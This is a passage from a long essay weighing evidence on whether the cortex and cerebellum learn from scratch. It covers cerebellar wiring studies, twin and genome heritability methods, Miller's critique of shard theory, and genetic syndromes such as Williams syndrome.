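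### Structured wiring in the mouse

The Marr–Albus theory has usually assumed that mossy fibres connect to granule cells at random. Nguyen, Thomas and colleagues tested this in *Structured cerebellar connectivity supports resilient pattern separation* (2022) by tracing the connections in a piece of an adult mouse's cerebellum. Their 2021 preprint, *Structured connectivity in the cerebellum enables noise-resilient pattern separation*, reports that pairs of granule cells shared two or more inputs more often than pairs in random networks with the same anatomy. The best-connected third of mossy-fibre endings also had four times as many partners as the worst-connected third. Further along the circuit, granule cells formed synapses with only about half of the Purkinje cells they touched.

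In simulations, this redundancy made the network better at distinguishing similar inputs despite noise, and barely reduced its capacity to represent different patterns. Wei-Chung Allen Lee, one of the researchers, suggested in an interview that granule cells may favour the more informative mossy fibres (Caruso, 2023, *A new field of neuroscience aims to map connections in the brain*).

Han, Meral and Lichtman (2026), in *Structured sampling of molecularly classified mossy fiber inputs by cerebellar granule cells*, found the opposite in another mouse, where granule cells shared inputs less often than expected by chance. They suggest that the results may differ because they examined the side of the cerebellum, while Nguyen and colleagues examined the middle.

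Their sample was much smaller, with 53 granule cells and 166 mossy-fibre endings, and the comparison with chance may be unfair. The random model seems to have used only those 166 endings, each of which was in the sample because at least one of the 53 cells connected to it. Shuffling the connections would leave some endings with no partners and give others several, so it would create extra sharing even if the real wiring were random. Han and colleagues also report that 11 cells were strongly biased towards one chemical type of mossy fibre and two towards the other. At their cutoff, chance alone would put about five cells in each group.

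Byrnes's argument depends on whether genes can predict what a given granule cell will respond to, and neither study tests this. Wiring can be highly ordered in each mouse and still differ from one mouse to the next. To test it, researchers would need to map the same region in several genetically identical mice, preferably before the cerebellum had much chance to learn. The mice in both studies were adults, so experience may have created some of the order.

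The idea that granule cells separate patterns has better support. The cells are so small and tightly packed that they are hard to record from individually, and an early attempt to find the expected code failed. Diedrichsen and McDougle report that newer recordings show sparse activity that combines different senses non-linearly, as Marr predicted. These recordings show that the inputs are thoroughly mixed, but not that the mixture is random.

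### Does the argument extend to the cortex?

Byrnes thinks random mixing also occurs in the hippocampus and in layer 4 of many areas of the neocortex, both of which have cells that anatomists call granule cells. The hippocampus is the more convincing case because it has to store similar events as separate memories, and its granule cells are commonly proposed as the mechanism.

The case for layer 4 is more doubtful. "Granule cell" originally described a small cell under the microscope, so the shared name isn't evidence of a shared function. Jan also objected that neighbouring cells in layer 4 often respond to similar things. If a cell in the next layer picks its inputs at random from neighbours that all prefer vertical edges, it will prefer vertical edges too. Evolution could therefore give the next layer some useful structure in advance. Jan added that connections from layer 4 aren't random,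 and that cortical neurons have orientation tuning before an animal has seen anything. Byrnes replied by asking whether that tuning would still be there without retinal waves.

Jan's first point seems right, and it applies wherever the cortex has an orderly map, such as the orientation maps of cats and monkeys. In mice, cells with different preferred angles are mixed together, so random connections would scramble the angles but still preserve position in the visual field. Random mixing makes a signal unreadable only if the inputs within a cell's reach differ from each other. That assumption is reasonable for cerebellar granule cells, which often combine inputs from different sources, but poor for much of the sensory cortex.

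### Stripes, reflexes and life without a cerebellum

Purkinje cells form long stripes, alternating between cells that contain a protein called zebrin and cells that lack it, and the layout of the stripes is much the same in every mouse. Valera, Binda and colleagues (2016) found, in *Stereotyped spatial patterns of functional synaptic connectivity in the cerebellar cortex*, that the connections from granule cells to Purkinje cells also follow repeatable patterns that depend on position, though these don't exactly match the anatomical boundaries. Different stripes receive climbing fibres from different parts of the inferior olive, so genes help determine what each stripe learns to predict. Byrnes would count this as architecture. The findings would be a problem for him only if they showed that the strengths of the connections within a stripe suited its task before any learning.

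In humans, many of the cerebellum's granule cells form during the first year after birth, so its connections can't be finished at birth. This fits with how clumsy babies are. But late growth alone is weak evidence of learning, because teeth also appear late and do so without any learning.

The cerebellum's role in reflexes is more informative. When you turn your head, your eyes turn the other way at nearly the same speed, which keeps the scene steady. If you put on glasses that magnify the scene, your eyes need to turn faster. The basic reflex runs through the brainstem, and the cerebellum helps adjust its strength. Blinking works in a similar way, since the response to a puff of air is innate and the response to a tone that comes before it is learned. Both cases fit Byrnes's division between innate circuits and the parts that learn from them.

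It is harder to explain why newborn calves seem to need a healthy cerebellum to stand. One possible explanation is that mossy and climbing fibres also send branches straight to the cerebellar nuclei, bypassing the granule cells, so random mixing wouldn't prevent genes from building a useful circuit there. Such a circuit would contradict Byrnes's claim that the whole cerebellum learns from scratch, even if he is right about its surface.

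A few people are born without a cerebellum. They tend to walk and talk late, but Byrnes points out that people can live independently and hold down a job without one. Any innate content in the cerebellum is therefore evidently not essential for language or social life. However, *The Cerebellum and Striatum in Reward Processing* associates early damage to an existing cerebellum with severe social difficulties, and ranks such damage around birth as the second-largest risk factor for autism, after having an identical twin with autism. The cerebellum might therefore help the rest of the brain develop social skills, but we would expect this association whether the cerebellum's contribution was innate or learned.

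### Is there a universal cerebellar transform?

The cerebellum contributes to language, memory and social understanding as well as movement, yet its circuitry looks much the same throughout. Jeremy Schmahmann proposed that it performs the same computation, the "universal cerebellar transform", in all these roles. On this view, it fine-tunes thought much as it fine-tunes movement. *Exploring the Effects of Cerebellar tDCS on Brain Connectivity Using Resting‐State fMRI* compares judging how far to tilt a glass of water to judging when to speak up in a group conversation. Byrnes strongly believes in cerebellar uniformity, for much the same reasons he believes in cortical uniformity.

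Nobody has worked out what the universal computation would be. Diedrichsen and McDougle see very little progress and cite growing evidence that the circuitry differs between regions. They recommend studying each connection between the cerebellum and the neocortex separately, without assuming they all do the same thing. *High cognitive violation of expectations is compromised in cerebellar ataxia*, a 2025 study of people with cerebellar damage, acknowledges that direct evidence of a shared mechanism outside movement is lacking.

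Researchers also disagree about the wiring the idea relies on. *Intrinsic brain network dynamics modulated by neural stimulation to cerebellum* (2026) describes each small fold of the cerebellum as part of a closed loop with a single area of the cerebral cortex. Diedrichsen and McDougle think several cortical areas may send signals to the same part of the cerebellum, especially in regions involved in thinking.

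The teaching signals may differ too. In most movement tasks, climbing fibres seem to signal errors. In some reward tasks, they signal that something surprising has happened, but not whether it was better or worse than expected. Such a signal doesn't specify which way a Purkinje cell should correct its output, so the textbook theory doesn't fully explain these cases.

Byrnes's definition allows a different learning algorithm in every region, so he can accept all these differences. But if regions don't all learn the same way, good evidence of learning in the regions that adjust blinks and eye movements is weak evidence about how the regions involved in language start out.

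## Twin and genome studies of personality, intelligence and moral values

Identical twins are usually more alike in personality, intelligence and political outlook than fraternal twins. Geoffrey Miller argued in 2022 that such findings contradict shard theory and its assumption that the cortex starts out random. His argument depends on what twin studies can show about how a trait develops.

### How the twin method works

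Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with genetic differences. It can be low even for a trait that genes produce in everyone. In *Heritability*, Byrnes gives the example of the number of arms people have, which varies mostly because of accidents, even though genes make people grow two. Divorce is heritable because genes affect personality and looks, which affect how marriages turn out, but presumably nobody has an innate circuit for divorce.

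Identical twins have almost the same DNA. Fraternal twins, like other siblings, share on average half of the genes that vary between people. The classical twin method uses this difference to divide the variation in a trait into three parts, which add up to 1:

- *A*, the additive effects of genes, which is the heritability
- *C*, the shared environment, meaning whatever else makes children in the same family alike
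- *E*, the non-shared environment, meaning whatever makes identical twins from the same home differ

Identical (monozygotic, or MZ) twins have all of *A* and *C* in common, while fraternal (dizygotic, or DZ) twins have half of *A* and all of *C*. The correlations between twins should therefore be

*r*_MZ = *A* + *C*

*r*_DZ = ½*A* + *C*

Solving these equations gives

*A* = 2(*r*_MZ − *r*_DZ)

*C* = 2*r*_DZ − *r*_MZ

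*E* = 1 − *r*_MZ

If scores on a sociability test correlate at 0.50 in identical twins and 0.30 in fraternal twins, the heritability is 2 × (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.40, the shared environment accounts for (2 × 0.30) − 0.50 = 0.10, and the non-shared environment accounts for the remaining 0.50.

The name "non-shared environment" is misleading. *Genetics of biologically based psychological differences* points out that the category also includes measurement error, random processes in the body and mutations that arise after conception. If chance determines which neighbouring cells connect in the cortex, those connections will differ between identical twins. The method will count any effect of those differences as environmental, even if the twins have had exactly the same experiences.

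### Where the formulas can go wrong

The most disputed assumption is that identical twins don't have more similar surroundings just because people know they are identical. If such special treatment added 0.05 to the identical twins' correlation in the example, the true heritability would be 0.30 instead of 0.40. Researchers have tested the assumption on twins whose parents were wrong about whether they were identical. Byrnes quotes the behaviour geneticist Eric Turkheimer, who thinks these tests generally support the assumption but still recommends some scepticism.

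Parents may also treat identical twins alike because the twins behave alike, and this doesn't violate the equal-environments assumption. If stubborn children provoke strict parenting, and the strictness later makes them anxious, a twin study would correctly count this anxiety as heritable, because the chain of causes began with the child's genes. So even a highly heritable trait may depend on how other people react to a child.

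Two other factors bias the estimates in opposite directions. People tend to have children with partners who resemble them, so fraternal twins may share more than half of the relevant genes. This makes the estimated heritability too low and the shared environment too high. Effects that depend on combinations of genes have the opposite result, because fraternal twins share only about a quarter of all pairs of genes. If a trait depended entirely on pairs, and identical twins correlated at 0.50, fraternal twins would correlate at about 0.125. Genes would explain half of the variation, but the formulas would give a heritability of 0.75 and an impossible −0.25 for the shared environment.

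### What twin studies find

*Fifty Years of Twin Studies* (Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues, 2015) combined virtually all the twin studies published between 1958 and 2012, covering 17,804 traits, from eye diseases to religious belief. On average, identical twins correlated at 0.64 and fraternal twins at 0.34, which gives a heritability of 0.60 and a shared environment of 0.04. But the studies' own estimates averaged 0.49 for heritability and 0.17 for shared environment. Researchers can't estimate the effects of shared environment and gene combinations at the same time, so they commonly use the observed correlations to choose which to include. Polderman and colleagues attribute the difference to this practice, which biases the average heritability downwards.

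None of the traits had an average heritability of zero. But about a third of the studies used American twins, and less than 6% came from Asia, Africa and South America combined. Heritability can differ between populations because it depends on how much genes and circumstances vary within each one.

*Personality Genomics* (Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical heritability of 30–60% for personality traits and adds that growing up in the same household doesn't usually make people more alike in personality. Heritability estimates for intelligence have been fairly steady for decades. *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics* describes a 1978 review of 30 twin studies that found an average of 46%. *Missing compared to what?* cites 54% for higher-level cognitive functions, based on Polderman and colleagues' data, with another 17% of the variation due to the shared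 environment.

Heritability estimates for values are less consistent. Twito and Knafo-Noam's *Beyond culture and the family* (2020) reviewed all published twin studies of abstract goals, such as caring for others, gaining power, seeking novelty and preserving tradition. Identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins in most cases, and the family environment generally mattered less than genes. The statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%. Leaving out estimates too small or too imprecise to be significant probably makes values look more heritable than they are. In Polderman and colleagues' data, social values were among the least heritable of 28 groups of traits, and the shared environment accounted for 27% of the variation in them.

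Moral foundations theory holds that moral judgment grows out of a few innate concerns, including care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Studies disagree about whether these concerns are heritable. In 2017 Kevin Smith and colleagues found little evidence of heritability, and people's scores changed considerably over time. In 2023 Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates reported substantial heritability. They analysed what people's scores on several foundations had in common, which removes some of the noise in each score. Noise counts as non-shared environment, so reducing it can raise the heritability estimate, which might explain part of the disagreement.

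Byrnes cites studies in which the shared family environment strongly influenced people's religious affiliation and political party, but not how liberal or conservative they were overall. We would expect this if genes influenced which ideas appeal to a person and the surroundings determined which ideas that person encountered, since no gene could specify a preference for the Republican Party.

However, *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation*, a study of twins and their families, finds that parents pass on authoritarian attitudes through the environment as well as through genes. It finds no significant environmental effect of parents on social dominance orientation, the belief that some groups should rank above others.

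### What researchers find in the DNA

Twin studies infer the influence of genes without examining DNA, while genome-wide association studies test common genetic variants one at a time for a link with a trait. Schwaba and colleagues report that common variants together explain only about 10% of the variation in a typical personality trait, far below the twin estimates. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* reports an even larger gap for behavioural problems, with heritability estimated at 6% in genome studies and 58% in twin studies.

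Geneticists call this gap missing heritability. Some of it could come from rare variants, which the usual studies don't measure. *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this using the complete genomes of 347,630 unrelated British people of European ancestry. Some pairs of unrelated people share slightly more DNA than others, and the researchers estimated heritability from how much more alike those pairs were. They made a separate estimate from relatives in the same database. The table compares both estimates with those from twin studies.

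| Trait | Twin studies | Relatives in the British database | Whole genomes of unrelated people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Height | 70–80% | 88% | 71% |
| Intelligence | 54% | 41% | 33% |
| Neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel low) | 48% | 21% | 19% |

Across the 34 traits studied, genome data accounted for about 88% of the heritability estimated from ordinary relatives. For intelligence and neuroticism, though, the estimates from genome data and from ordinary relatives are both well below those from twins.

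The whole-genome figures may include some environmental effects, because people in different parts of Britain differ slightly in their DNA and also in their schools and incomes. *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, by the geneticist Sasha Gusev, shows that correcting for ancestry and then for birthplace lowered the estimates for education and intelligence from 48–61% to 32–34%. The same corrections hardly changed the estimate for height.

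Comparing siblings avoids this problem. Siblings share half their DNA on average, but the amount varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. If a trait has a heritability of 0.40, pairs who share 54% should correlate only 0.40 × 0.08 = 0.032 more strongly than pairs who share 46%, so detecting the difference takes a very large sample. *Nature, nurture, and socioeconomic outcomes* (Markel, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2025) used about 80,000 sibling pairs and found sizeable genetic influences on risk tolerance, wellbeing and cognitive performance. It also found robust evidence of family influence on education. Gusev gives the paper's estimate of the heritability of education as 7.6%, with a standard error of 9.5 percentage points, which makes it indistinguishable from zero. *Within-family effect of ancestry on complex traits in a Mexican population* also reports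 no detectable genetic variation in education, but says this could be a sampling error.

Gusev concludes that twin studies overestimate heritability about twofold. By his count, estimates from three newer methods average around 30% for a variety of traits, while twin studies of similar traits give 50–60%. He thinks the extra similarity of identical twins comes from their environment.

Others read the same results differently. In *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes the argument that the British database used a short, unreliable intelligence test. Correcting for this would raise the whole-genome estimate from 33% to about 55%. But the correction applies only to intelligence, and the whole-genome estimates are lower than the twin estimates for most traits, even blood measurements. This makes it harder to attribute the gap to the way parents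 treat twins. Alexander considers the dispute unresolved.

For personality, gene combinations may explain much of the gap. *The genetics of neuroticism* mentions a review in which average heritability was 47% in twin studies and 22% in studies of other relatives and adoptees. Combinations would produce this difference because only identical twins share all of them. Byrnes favours this explanation for personality and mental health, but thinks the gap for height and probably intelligence comes mostly from the limits of genetic studies. Gusev replies that, for most of the traits studied so far, the newer methods show little sign that combinations matter.

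The outcome would matter much more for predicting a person's character from DNA than for the learning-from-scratch hypothesis, which is consistent with genes explaining either 30% or 60% of the differences between people.

### Miller's case against shard theory

Miller draws on this field to argue that shard theory leaves too little for genes to do. He regards it as a version of the blank slate, with a few crude innate rewards that everyone shares, and differences between people that come from family and culture. His evidence against it falls into three parts:

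- Nearly every kind of value that researchers have studied is heritable, including preferences in food and partners, attitudes to risk, religiosity and politics (at about 40%). The family environment has little effect on many of them.
- Heritability often rises with age. Miller cites a review that puts the heritability of intelligence at about 20% in infancy and 80% in adulthood. If genes only set up the reward system before birth and experience did the rest, he argues, heritability should fall.
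- The structure of the cortex is itself heritable.

The weak effect of families looks like the most serious problem for a theory based on reward. Parents praise and punish their children for years, so one might expect children raised together to end up with similar values.

In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes accepts that adult personality depends heavily on genes and little on parenting. He thinks learning from scratch predicts this, because the rewards that matter are inside the child's head. A child who finds defiant thoughts rewarding gets an immediate reward for each one, perhaps 3,000 times a day. Parental praise comes a few times a day, often fails to reinforce what the parent intended, and may not feel rewarding at all.

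Byrnes also thinks people keep learning after they leave home. As they change jobs, friends and cities, they try new ways of living and keep the ones that suit their innate reward function. That function differs between people, partly for genetic reasons, so genes influence which ways of living they keep. He imagines a girl whose reward function would make authoritarian ideas appealing, but who grows up without hearing any. She can't become an authoritarian until she hears those ideas, so the influence of her genes appears late. The reward function also changes with age, for example when sex drive increases at puberty.

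Byrnes mentions regional accents and some childhood phobias as exceptions that tend to last. One commenter objected that there are too many possible ways of living for anyone to try them all, so someone whose early life led in one direction might never discover a way that suited them better. If so, chance events in childhood could have lasting effects, which would help explain why identical twins differ.

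The example of Alice is less well supported than the general argument. The twin-family study of authoritarianism was designed partly to test whether genetic differences grow as young people choose their own surroundings. Authoritarianism varied more among young adults than among adolescents, but the increase came from surroundings that twins share with each other but not with their other siblings, rather than from genes. Byrnes also admits that he doesn't know what kind of innate reward would make authoritarian ideas, or defiant thoughts, appealing. Until someone can describe one, his account doesn't explain why authoritarianism is heritable, only how a trait like it could be.

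Miller's claim that heritability rises with age also needs qualifying. The rise is well established for intelligence, but Polderman and colleagues found that heritability averaged across all traits fell somewhat after adolescence. Miller himself cites an analysis in which the heritability of personality declined slightly with age.

Turner replies to the evidence on heritability with the example of mathematics. Mathematical ability seems to be heritable, but our distant ancestors had little use for mathematics, so evolution probably didn't build a circuit for it. Turner suggests that people may instead inherit different learning settings in the areas of cortex that come to handle mathematics, or slightly different rules for how neurons connect at random. Biases and values could be heritable in the same way.

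Genes can also affect personality indirectly. A commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that aggressive people are more dangerous to someone who is small and weak. Such a person might learn to be more fearful, and that fearfulness would be heritable because body size is heritable.

Pope was surprised that Miller saw shard theory as a blank-slate view. He guessed that genes explain about half the variation in a typical trait, including values. He said shard theory predicts no particular level of heritability, though it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism. If so, Miller's figures neither refute nor support the theory.

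### A population of random learners

A simple model shows how a trait can be heritable in a population whose members all start with random connections. Each learner has one connection, with strength *w*, that determines how much it likes company. The starting strength *w*₀ is random, even in identical twins. Each time the learner meets others, it receives a reward *g*, and the connection changes by the same rule as in the spider example:

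Δ*w* = 0.1 × (*g* − *w*)

The size of *g* is inherited. It is the same in identical twins and correlates at 0.5 in fraternal twins. Everyone lives in the same world and meets others equally often. After *n* meetings,

*w* = *a* × *w*₀ + (1 − *a*) × *g*, where *a* = 0.9ⁿ

The random start fades with experience and the inherited reward takes over. If *w*₀ and *g* vary equally between learners, the correlation between identical twins is

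*r*_MZ = (1 − *a*)² / [*a*² + (1 − *a*)²]

The correlation between fraternal twins is half of this. A researcher who applied the twin formulas would get these results:

| Meetings so far | Heritability | Shared environment | Non-shared environment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 5 | 32% | 0% | 68% |
| 10 | 78% | 0% | 22% |
| 20 | 98% | 0% | 2% |

Liking company is therefore heritable, and becomes more heritable with age, even though no learner was born liking it. The learners' surroundings are identical, so all of the "non-shared environment" in the table is random wiring.

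Turner's explanation works in the same model. Suppose two learners start at 0 and receive the same reward, but one inherits a learning rate of 0.1 and the other 0.2. After five meetings, the first has moved 41% of the way to its final level and the second 67%. Their genes made them differ without affecting what either finds rewarding.

In real people, the effects of random wiring might never fade completely. Suppose that adult sociability is the sum of three independent influences: an inherited reward with a variance of 4, the family's social life with a variance of 1, and lasting effects of random wiring with a variance of 5, for a total variance of 10. Identical twins would correlate at (4 + 1)/10 = 0.50 and fraternal twins at (2 + 1)/10 = 0.30, as in the first worked example.

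But a very different population would produce the same correlations. In this one, genes wire sociability directly into the cortex before birth, with the same variance of 4, and luck in friendships accounts for the variance of 5. Researchers couldn't distinguish the two populations with a twin study of any size.

This is why heritability hardly tests the hypothesis, which is about the state in which every cortex begins. Heritability is about differences between people, so if everyone had the same innate fear of death, wired directly into the cortex, the heritability of that fear would be zero. Miller cites an analysis of 476 heritability estimates in which the behaviour of invertebrates was about as heritable as that of vertebrates. Invertebrates have no cortex, so the heritability of an animal's behaviour reveals little about how its brain is built.

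The twin results are evidence against the view Miller attributes to shard theory, in which everyone has the same few rewards and upbringing explains the rest. Someone who believes the cortex learns from scratch has to accept that people inherit differences in their rewards, their learning settings, or something else that shapes what they learn.

### Is the cortex itself heritable?

Miller's third argument is more relevant because it concerns the brain and not just behaviour. He cites brain-imaging studies which found that genes influenced the wiring between regions throughout the neocortex. In one study, genes influenced the pattern of connections among 39 cortical regions more than the shared environment did. The amount of myelin, the fatty insulation around nerve fibres, was also heritable throughout the neocortex. Miller argues that these findings directly contradict shard theory's assumption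 that the cortex starts out random.

Byrnes replied that Miller had overlooked the word "locally". Brain-imaging studies of twins measure large-scale wiring and differences between areas, which Byrnes already attributes to genes.

No scan of a living person, however fine, can show whether one particular neuron connects to its neighbour. *Connectome-based spatial statistics enabling large-scale population analyses of human connectome across cohorts* (2026) describes a way to estimate heritability for individual "fibres", but these are paths that a computer reconstructs from the movement of water in brain tissue, and each one stands for a great many axons.

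Patterns of response bear more directly on the hypothesis. In 2007 Thad Polk and colleagues scanned twins while they looked at pictures. In the part of the visual cortex that recognizes objects, the patterns of activity for faces and places were more alike in identical twins than in fraternal twins. The researchers found no such difference for made-up words. Humans have always needed to recognize faces and places, but writing is only a few thousand years old, so the result suggests that genes influence how the cortex responds to things that mattered during evolution.

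The similarity between identical twins' brain scans doesn't show that genes act through local wiring. Each point in such a scan averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons. Identical twins also have more similarly shaped brains, so the same area is more likely to fall at the same point in both scans. They may also look at faces in similar ways, because they have inherited similar eyes and interests, so their cortex learns from similar input. Scanning twins in the first weeks of life would reduce this last problem but not the other two.

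In 2002 Matthias Kaschube and colleagues compared the orientation maps of cats and found that the patches of neurons that prefer similar angles were more alike in size and shape in related cats than in unrelated ones. Genes could influence patch size across the whole map without determining which angle any particular neuron prefers. The finding is therefore evidence of heritable architecture, which Byrnes accepts.

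As with the cerebellum, a stronger test would be to map the same patch of cortex in several genetically identical newborn mice. If their connections were no more alike than cell type and distance predict, the remaining differences would be due to chance, and in a twin study they would count as non-shared environment.

Experiments on flies show that such differences can affect behaviour. In 2020 Gerit Linneweber and colleagues reported that one group of visual neurons is wired differently on the left and right sides of a fly's brain. The degree of asymmetry varies between flies and isn't inherited. The more asymmetrical the wiring, the more directly the fly walked towards an object. The researchers had thus traced a lasting individual trait to chance in the development of particular neurons. Nobody has yet done this for a human personality trait.

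## Genetic syndromes with distinctive social and cognitive profiles

Twin studies can show that genes influence how sociable people are, but not which genes do so or where in the brain they act. Researchers can learn more about both from rare genetic syndromes. People with Williams syndrome are missing one copy of about 26 neighbouring genes, and most are strikingly eager to approach strangers. Even if losing these copies changes how someone feels about strangers, it doesn't follow that the genes normally build that feeling into the brain.

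That doesn't follow, because damage to a part can disrupt a function the part doesn't contain. A car with a flat tyre pulls to one side, but nobody thinks the tyre holds instructions for driving straight. A deletion could change a person's mind in at least four ways without removing any innate content from the cortex:

- **Altered reward:** innate circuits might respond more strongly to a smile, so that the cortex learns to seek people out.
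- **Altered sensory input:** unusual eye movements or hearing would give the cortex different things to learn from.
- **Altered learning settings:** synapses might change too quickly, too slowly or at the wrong age, perhaps only in some regions.
- **Altered wiring:** long-range connections might be sparse or slow, so that signals arrive weak or late.

Byrnes can accept all four. A syndrome would count against his view only if the missing genes normally give the cortex, striatum or cerebellum something useful before any learning.

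### Williams syndrome

About one baby in 7,500 has Williams syndrome. *Modeling Williams syndrome from a neurodevelopmental perspective* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to the loss of 1.5 to 1.8 million base pairs from one copy of chromosome 7, at 7q11.23, which leaves the person with a single copy of 26 to 28 genes. The syndrome affects the heart, the blood vessels and the shape of the face. The average IQ is between 50 and 60, though individuals range from 40 to 100. People with the syndrome find spatial tasks especially hard, while language is a relative strength.

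*The social phenotype of Williams syndrome* describes a strong drive to approach strangers and an unusual bias towards positive emotion. But Chen and colleagues note that children with the syndrome have trouble keeping friends, probably in part because they stand too close and share few interests with their peers. *Autistic Traits, Pragmatic Difficulties, and Adaptive Outcomes in Williams Syndrome* warns against mistaking sociability for social competence and reports that some people with the syndrome have social difficulties that overlap with those of autism.

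The deletion therefore seems to make people with Williams syndrome more drawn to others without making them better at understanding others. Altered reward would produce this pattern. Byrnes's essay *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* places the innate reactions behind human social behaviour in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and a stronger signal from these regions could lead someone with an ordinary cortex to learn to love company. The finding in *Social feedback enhances learning in Williams syndrome* fits this explanation. However, a child whose friendliness is usually met with smiles might also learn to value social feedback, so the finding doesn't show that the reward is innate.

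Brain scans do little to narrow down the possible explanations. Chen and colleagues report that total brain volume is 10–15% below normal, with further reductions in areas that process visual and spatial information. Researchers link unusual connections between the amygdala and the prefrontal cortex to both the sociability and the anxiety.

### An extra copy of the same genes

Some people have an extra copy of the region instead of a missing one. Researchers described the first case only in 2005, in a patient with severely delayed speech, according to *A Comparison of Adaptive Functioning*. *Transcription Factor 2I Regulates Neuronal Development via TRPC3 in 7q11.23 Disorder Models* compares the two profiles. People with the deletion are overfriendly, relatively good at language and anxious mainly about things other than people. People with the duplication tend to have delayed speech and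 social anxiety, and some have autism, though reports disagree about how many.

Chen and colleagues list attention problems, anxiety and mild to moderate intellectual disability in both syndromes. But sociability seems to vary with the number of copies of the region, with one copy making people more sociable than usual and three making them less so. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the region contains a plan for a social module, since losing one of the two usual copies should hardly make people more sociable. Someone who believes in innate cortical content could reply that the genes build a circuit that restrains people from approaching strangers. The number of copies could instead affect the strength of a reward or the speed of a connection, so the comparison doesn't settle which explanation is right.

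### GTF2I in mice

Much of the research on sociability concerns one gene in the region, GTF2I, whose protein regulates the activity of other genes throughout the body. *The sociability spectrum* reports that people with unusual deletions that spare GTF2I have the typical facial features and spatial difficulties but not the extreme sociability.

In 2019 Boaz Barak and colleagues deleted the mouse version of this gene, Gtf2i, only in the excitatory neurons of the forebrain, starting in the embryo. The mice spent more time in close contact with other mice and had a stronger preference for an unfamiliar mouse over an object. They were also more anxious in open spaces. In the cortex of one-month-old mutant mice, 70% of the genes with reduced activity were involved in insulating nerve fibres with myelin. The mutant mice had thinner myelin, and signals took longer to cross between the hemispheres.

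Two weeks of clemastine, which promotes the growth of myelin, brought the mice's social preference back to normal. A single dose of 4-aminopyridine, which helps poorly insulated fibres conduct signals, did the same.

Most excitatory forebrain neurons are in the cortex as Byrnes broadly defines it, so this experiment implicates the part of the brain that he says learns from scratch. Chen and colleagues describe further evidence of this: in mice missing the whole region, extra Gtf2i in the hippocampus partly reversed the excess sociability. Both results count against the idea that the deletion works only by changing a reward signal in the hypothalamus. The effect of a single dose does too, since a mouse that had spent weeks learning to find company rewarding would presumably not unlearn it so quickly.

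Altered wiring explains these results better. In mice with the same forebrain deletion, *Altered White Matter and microRNA Expression in a Murine Model* found signs of fewer fibres in several large tracts, including the stria terminalis, which connects the amygdala with the hypothalamus. Innate social circuits might therefore be intact but receive weak or late signals from the cortex. This doesn't show whether those cortical signals were innate or learned, because faster conduction would help a learned circuit as much as an innate one.

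The mice are also an imperfect model because Barak and colleagues removed both copies of the gene, while people with Williams syndrome still have one. But mice missing one copy throughout the body did have thinner myelin and a stronger social preference. Frontal cortex from people with the syndrome also had thinner myelin, but the tissue came from only three people.

Other experiments limit what GTF2I can explain:

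- Martin, Iceberg and Allaf (2017), in *Consistent hypersocial behavior in mice carrying a deletion of Gtf2i*, found that mice with an extra copy were not less sociable than normal, so the duplication syndrome may depend on other genes or on something that differs between mice and humans.
- Nygaard, Maloney and colleagues (2023), in *Extensive characterization of a Williams syndrome murine model*, restored a neighbouring gene, Gtf2ird1, in mice with the full deletion. This improved some movement tasks but had no effect on sociability.
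- So, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Unaltered empathy-related behaviors in Williams–Beuren syndrome mouse models*, tested whether the mice also showed the heightened empathy that clinicians describe in people. Their empathy-related behaviour was normal.

The last result suggests that being drawn to others and caring about their feelings have at least partly different causes, so a mouse's preference for a stranger is a poor model of human kindness.

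Researchers are still finding other ways the deletion could affect the brain. *A Del(5Ncf1-Fkbp6) mouse model of Williams syndrome* reports that mice with a long deletion have abnormal blood vessels in the brain, as well as hearing and movement problems.

### Friendly dogs

The same stretch of DNA may have helped make dogs friendly. Bridgett vonHoldt and colleagues compared the behaviour of 18 dogs and 10 wolves that were used to people, then analysed DNA from 16 of the dogs and 8 of the wolves (Princeton University, 2017). Los Angeles Times' *Scientists find key ‘friendliness’ genes that distinguish dogs from wolves* (2017) reports that variants in GTF2I and two nearby genes were much more common in the most sociable animals.

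Most of those animals were dogs. Dogs differ from wolves in many genes, so any variant that is common in dogs will tend to correlate with friendliness in a mixed group, whether or not it affects behavior. With only 24 animals, it is hard to check the link within each species.

Tandon, Kubinyi and colleagues (2024), in *Canine hyper-sociability structural variants associated with altered three-dimensional chromatin state*, looked for a mechanism in the brainstems of elderly dogs. The version of GTF2I linked to friendliness lacks a 187-base-pair insertion found in the ancestral version. In six dogs, the insertion changed how the surrounding DNA folded. It didn't change the gene's overall activity, though dogs without it may use one segment of the gene less. The researchers chose the brainstem because it contains neurons relevant to social behaviour, but they didn't compare it with the cortex,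 so the dog research doesn't show which part of the brain makes dogs friendly. GTF2I may not be the main gene either, since *WBSCR Locus*, a 2025 review, also argues for GALNT17, another gene in the region.

### Missing modules or different development?

Researchers have argued longer about the uneven abilities in Williams syndrome than about the sociability. In the 1990s, Steven Pinker contrasted the syndrome with specific language impairment, in which children have trouble with language despite normal intelligence. In 1999, he wrote that the genes behind Williams syndrome "impair their intelligence while sparing their grammar", and that the genes behind specific language impairment do the reverse. Pinker took this as evidence that language is a specialization of the brain, with its own genetic basis.

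The psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith, who had co-written *Rethinking Innateness* with Elman, thought this treated children like adults with strokes. A stroke can destroy one part of an adult brain and leave the rest working, but a missing gene affects the brain from the start, so every part develops differently. In *Elementary, my dear Watson, the clue is in the genes* (2001), she argued that genes are more likely to influence broad properties such as the timing of development, the density of neurons and their firing thresholds. Byrnes accepts that all of these can be innate in the cortex.

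Part of the evidence came from people with smaller deletions. Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues studied four people who lacked a copy of LIMK1, a gene that a 1996 study had linked to spatial problems and that newspapers had announced as a gene for spatial cognition. None of the four had a particular weakness in spatial tasks. One of them, an eight-year-old girl, was missing 13 of the 17 genes then known in the region, and her intelligence was well above average. Losing LIMK1 may contribute to the spatial problems, but it evidently isn't enough to cause them.

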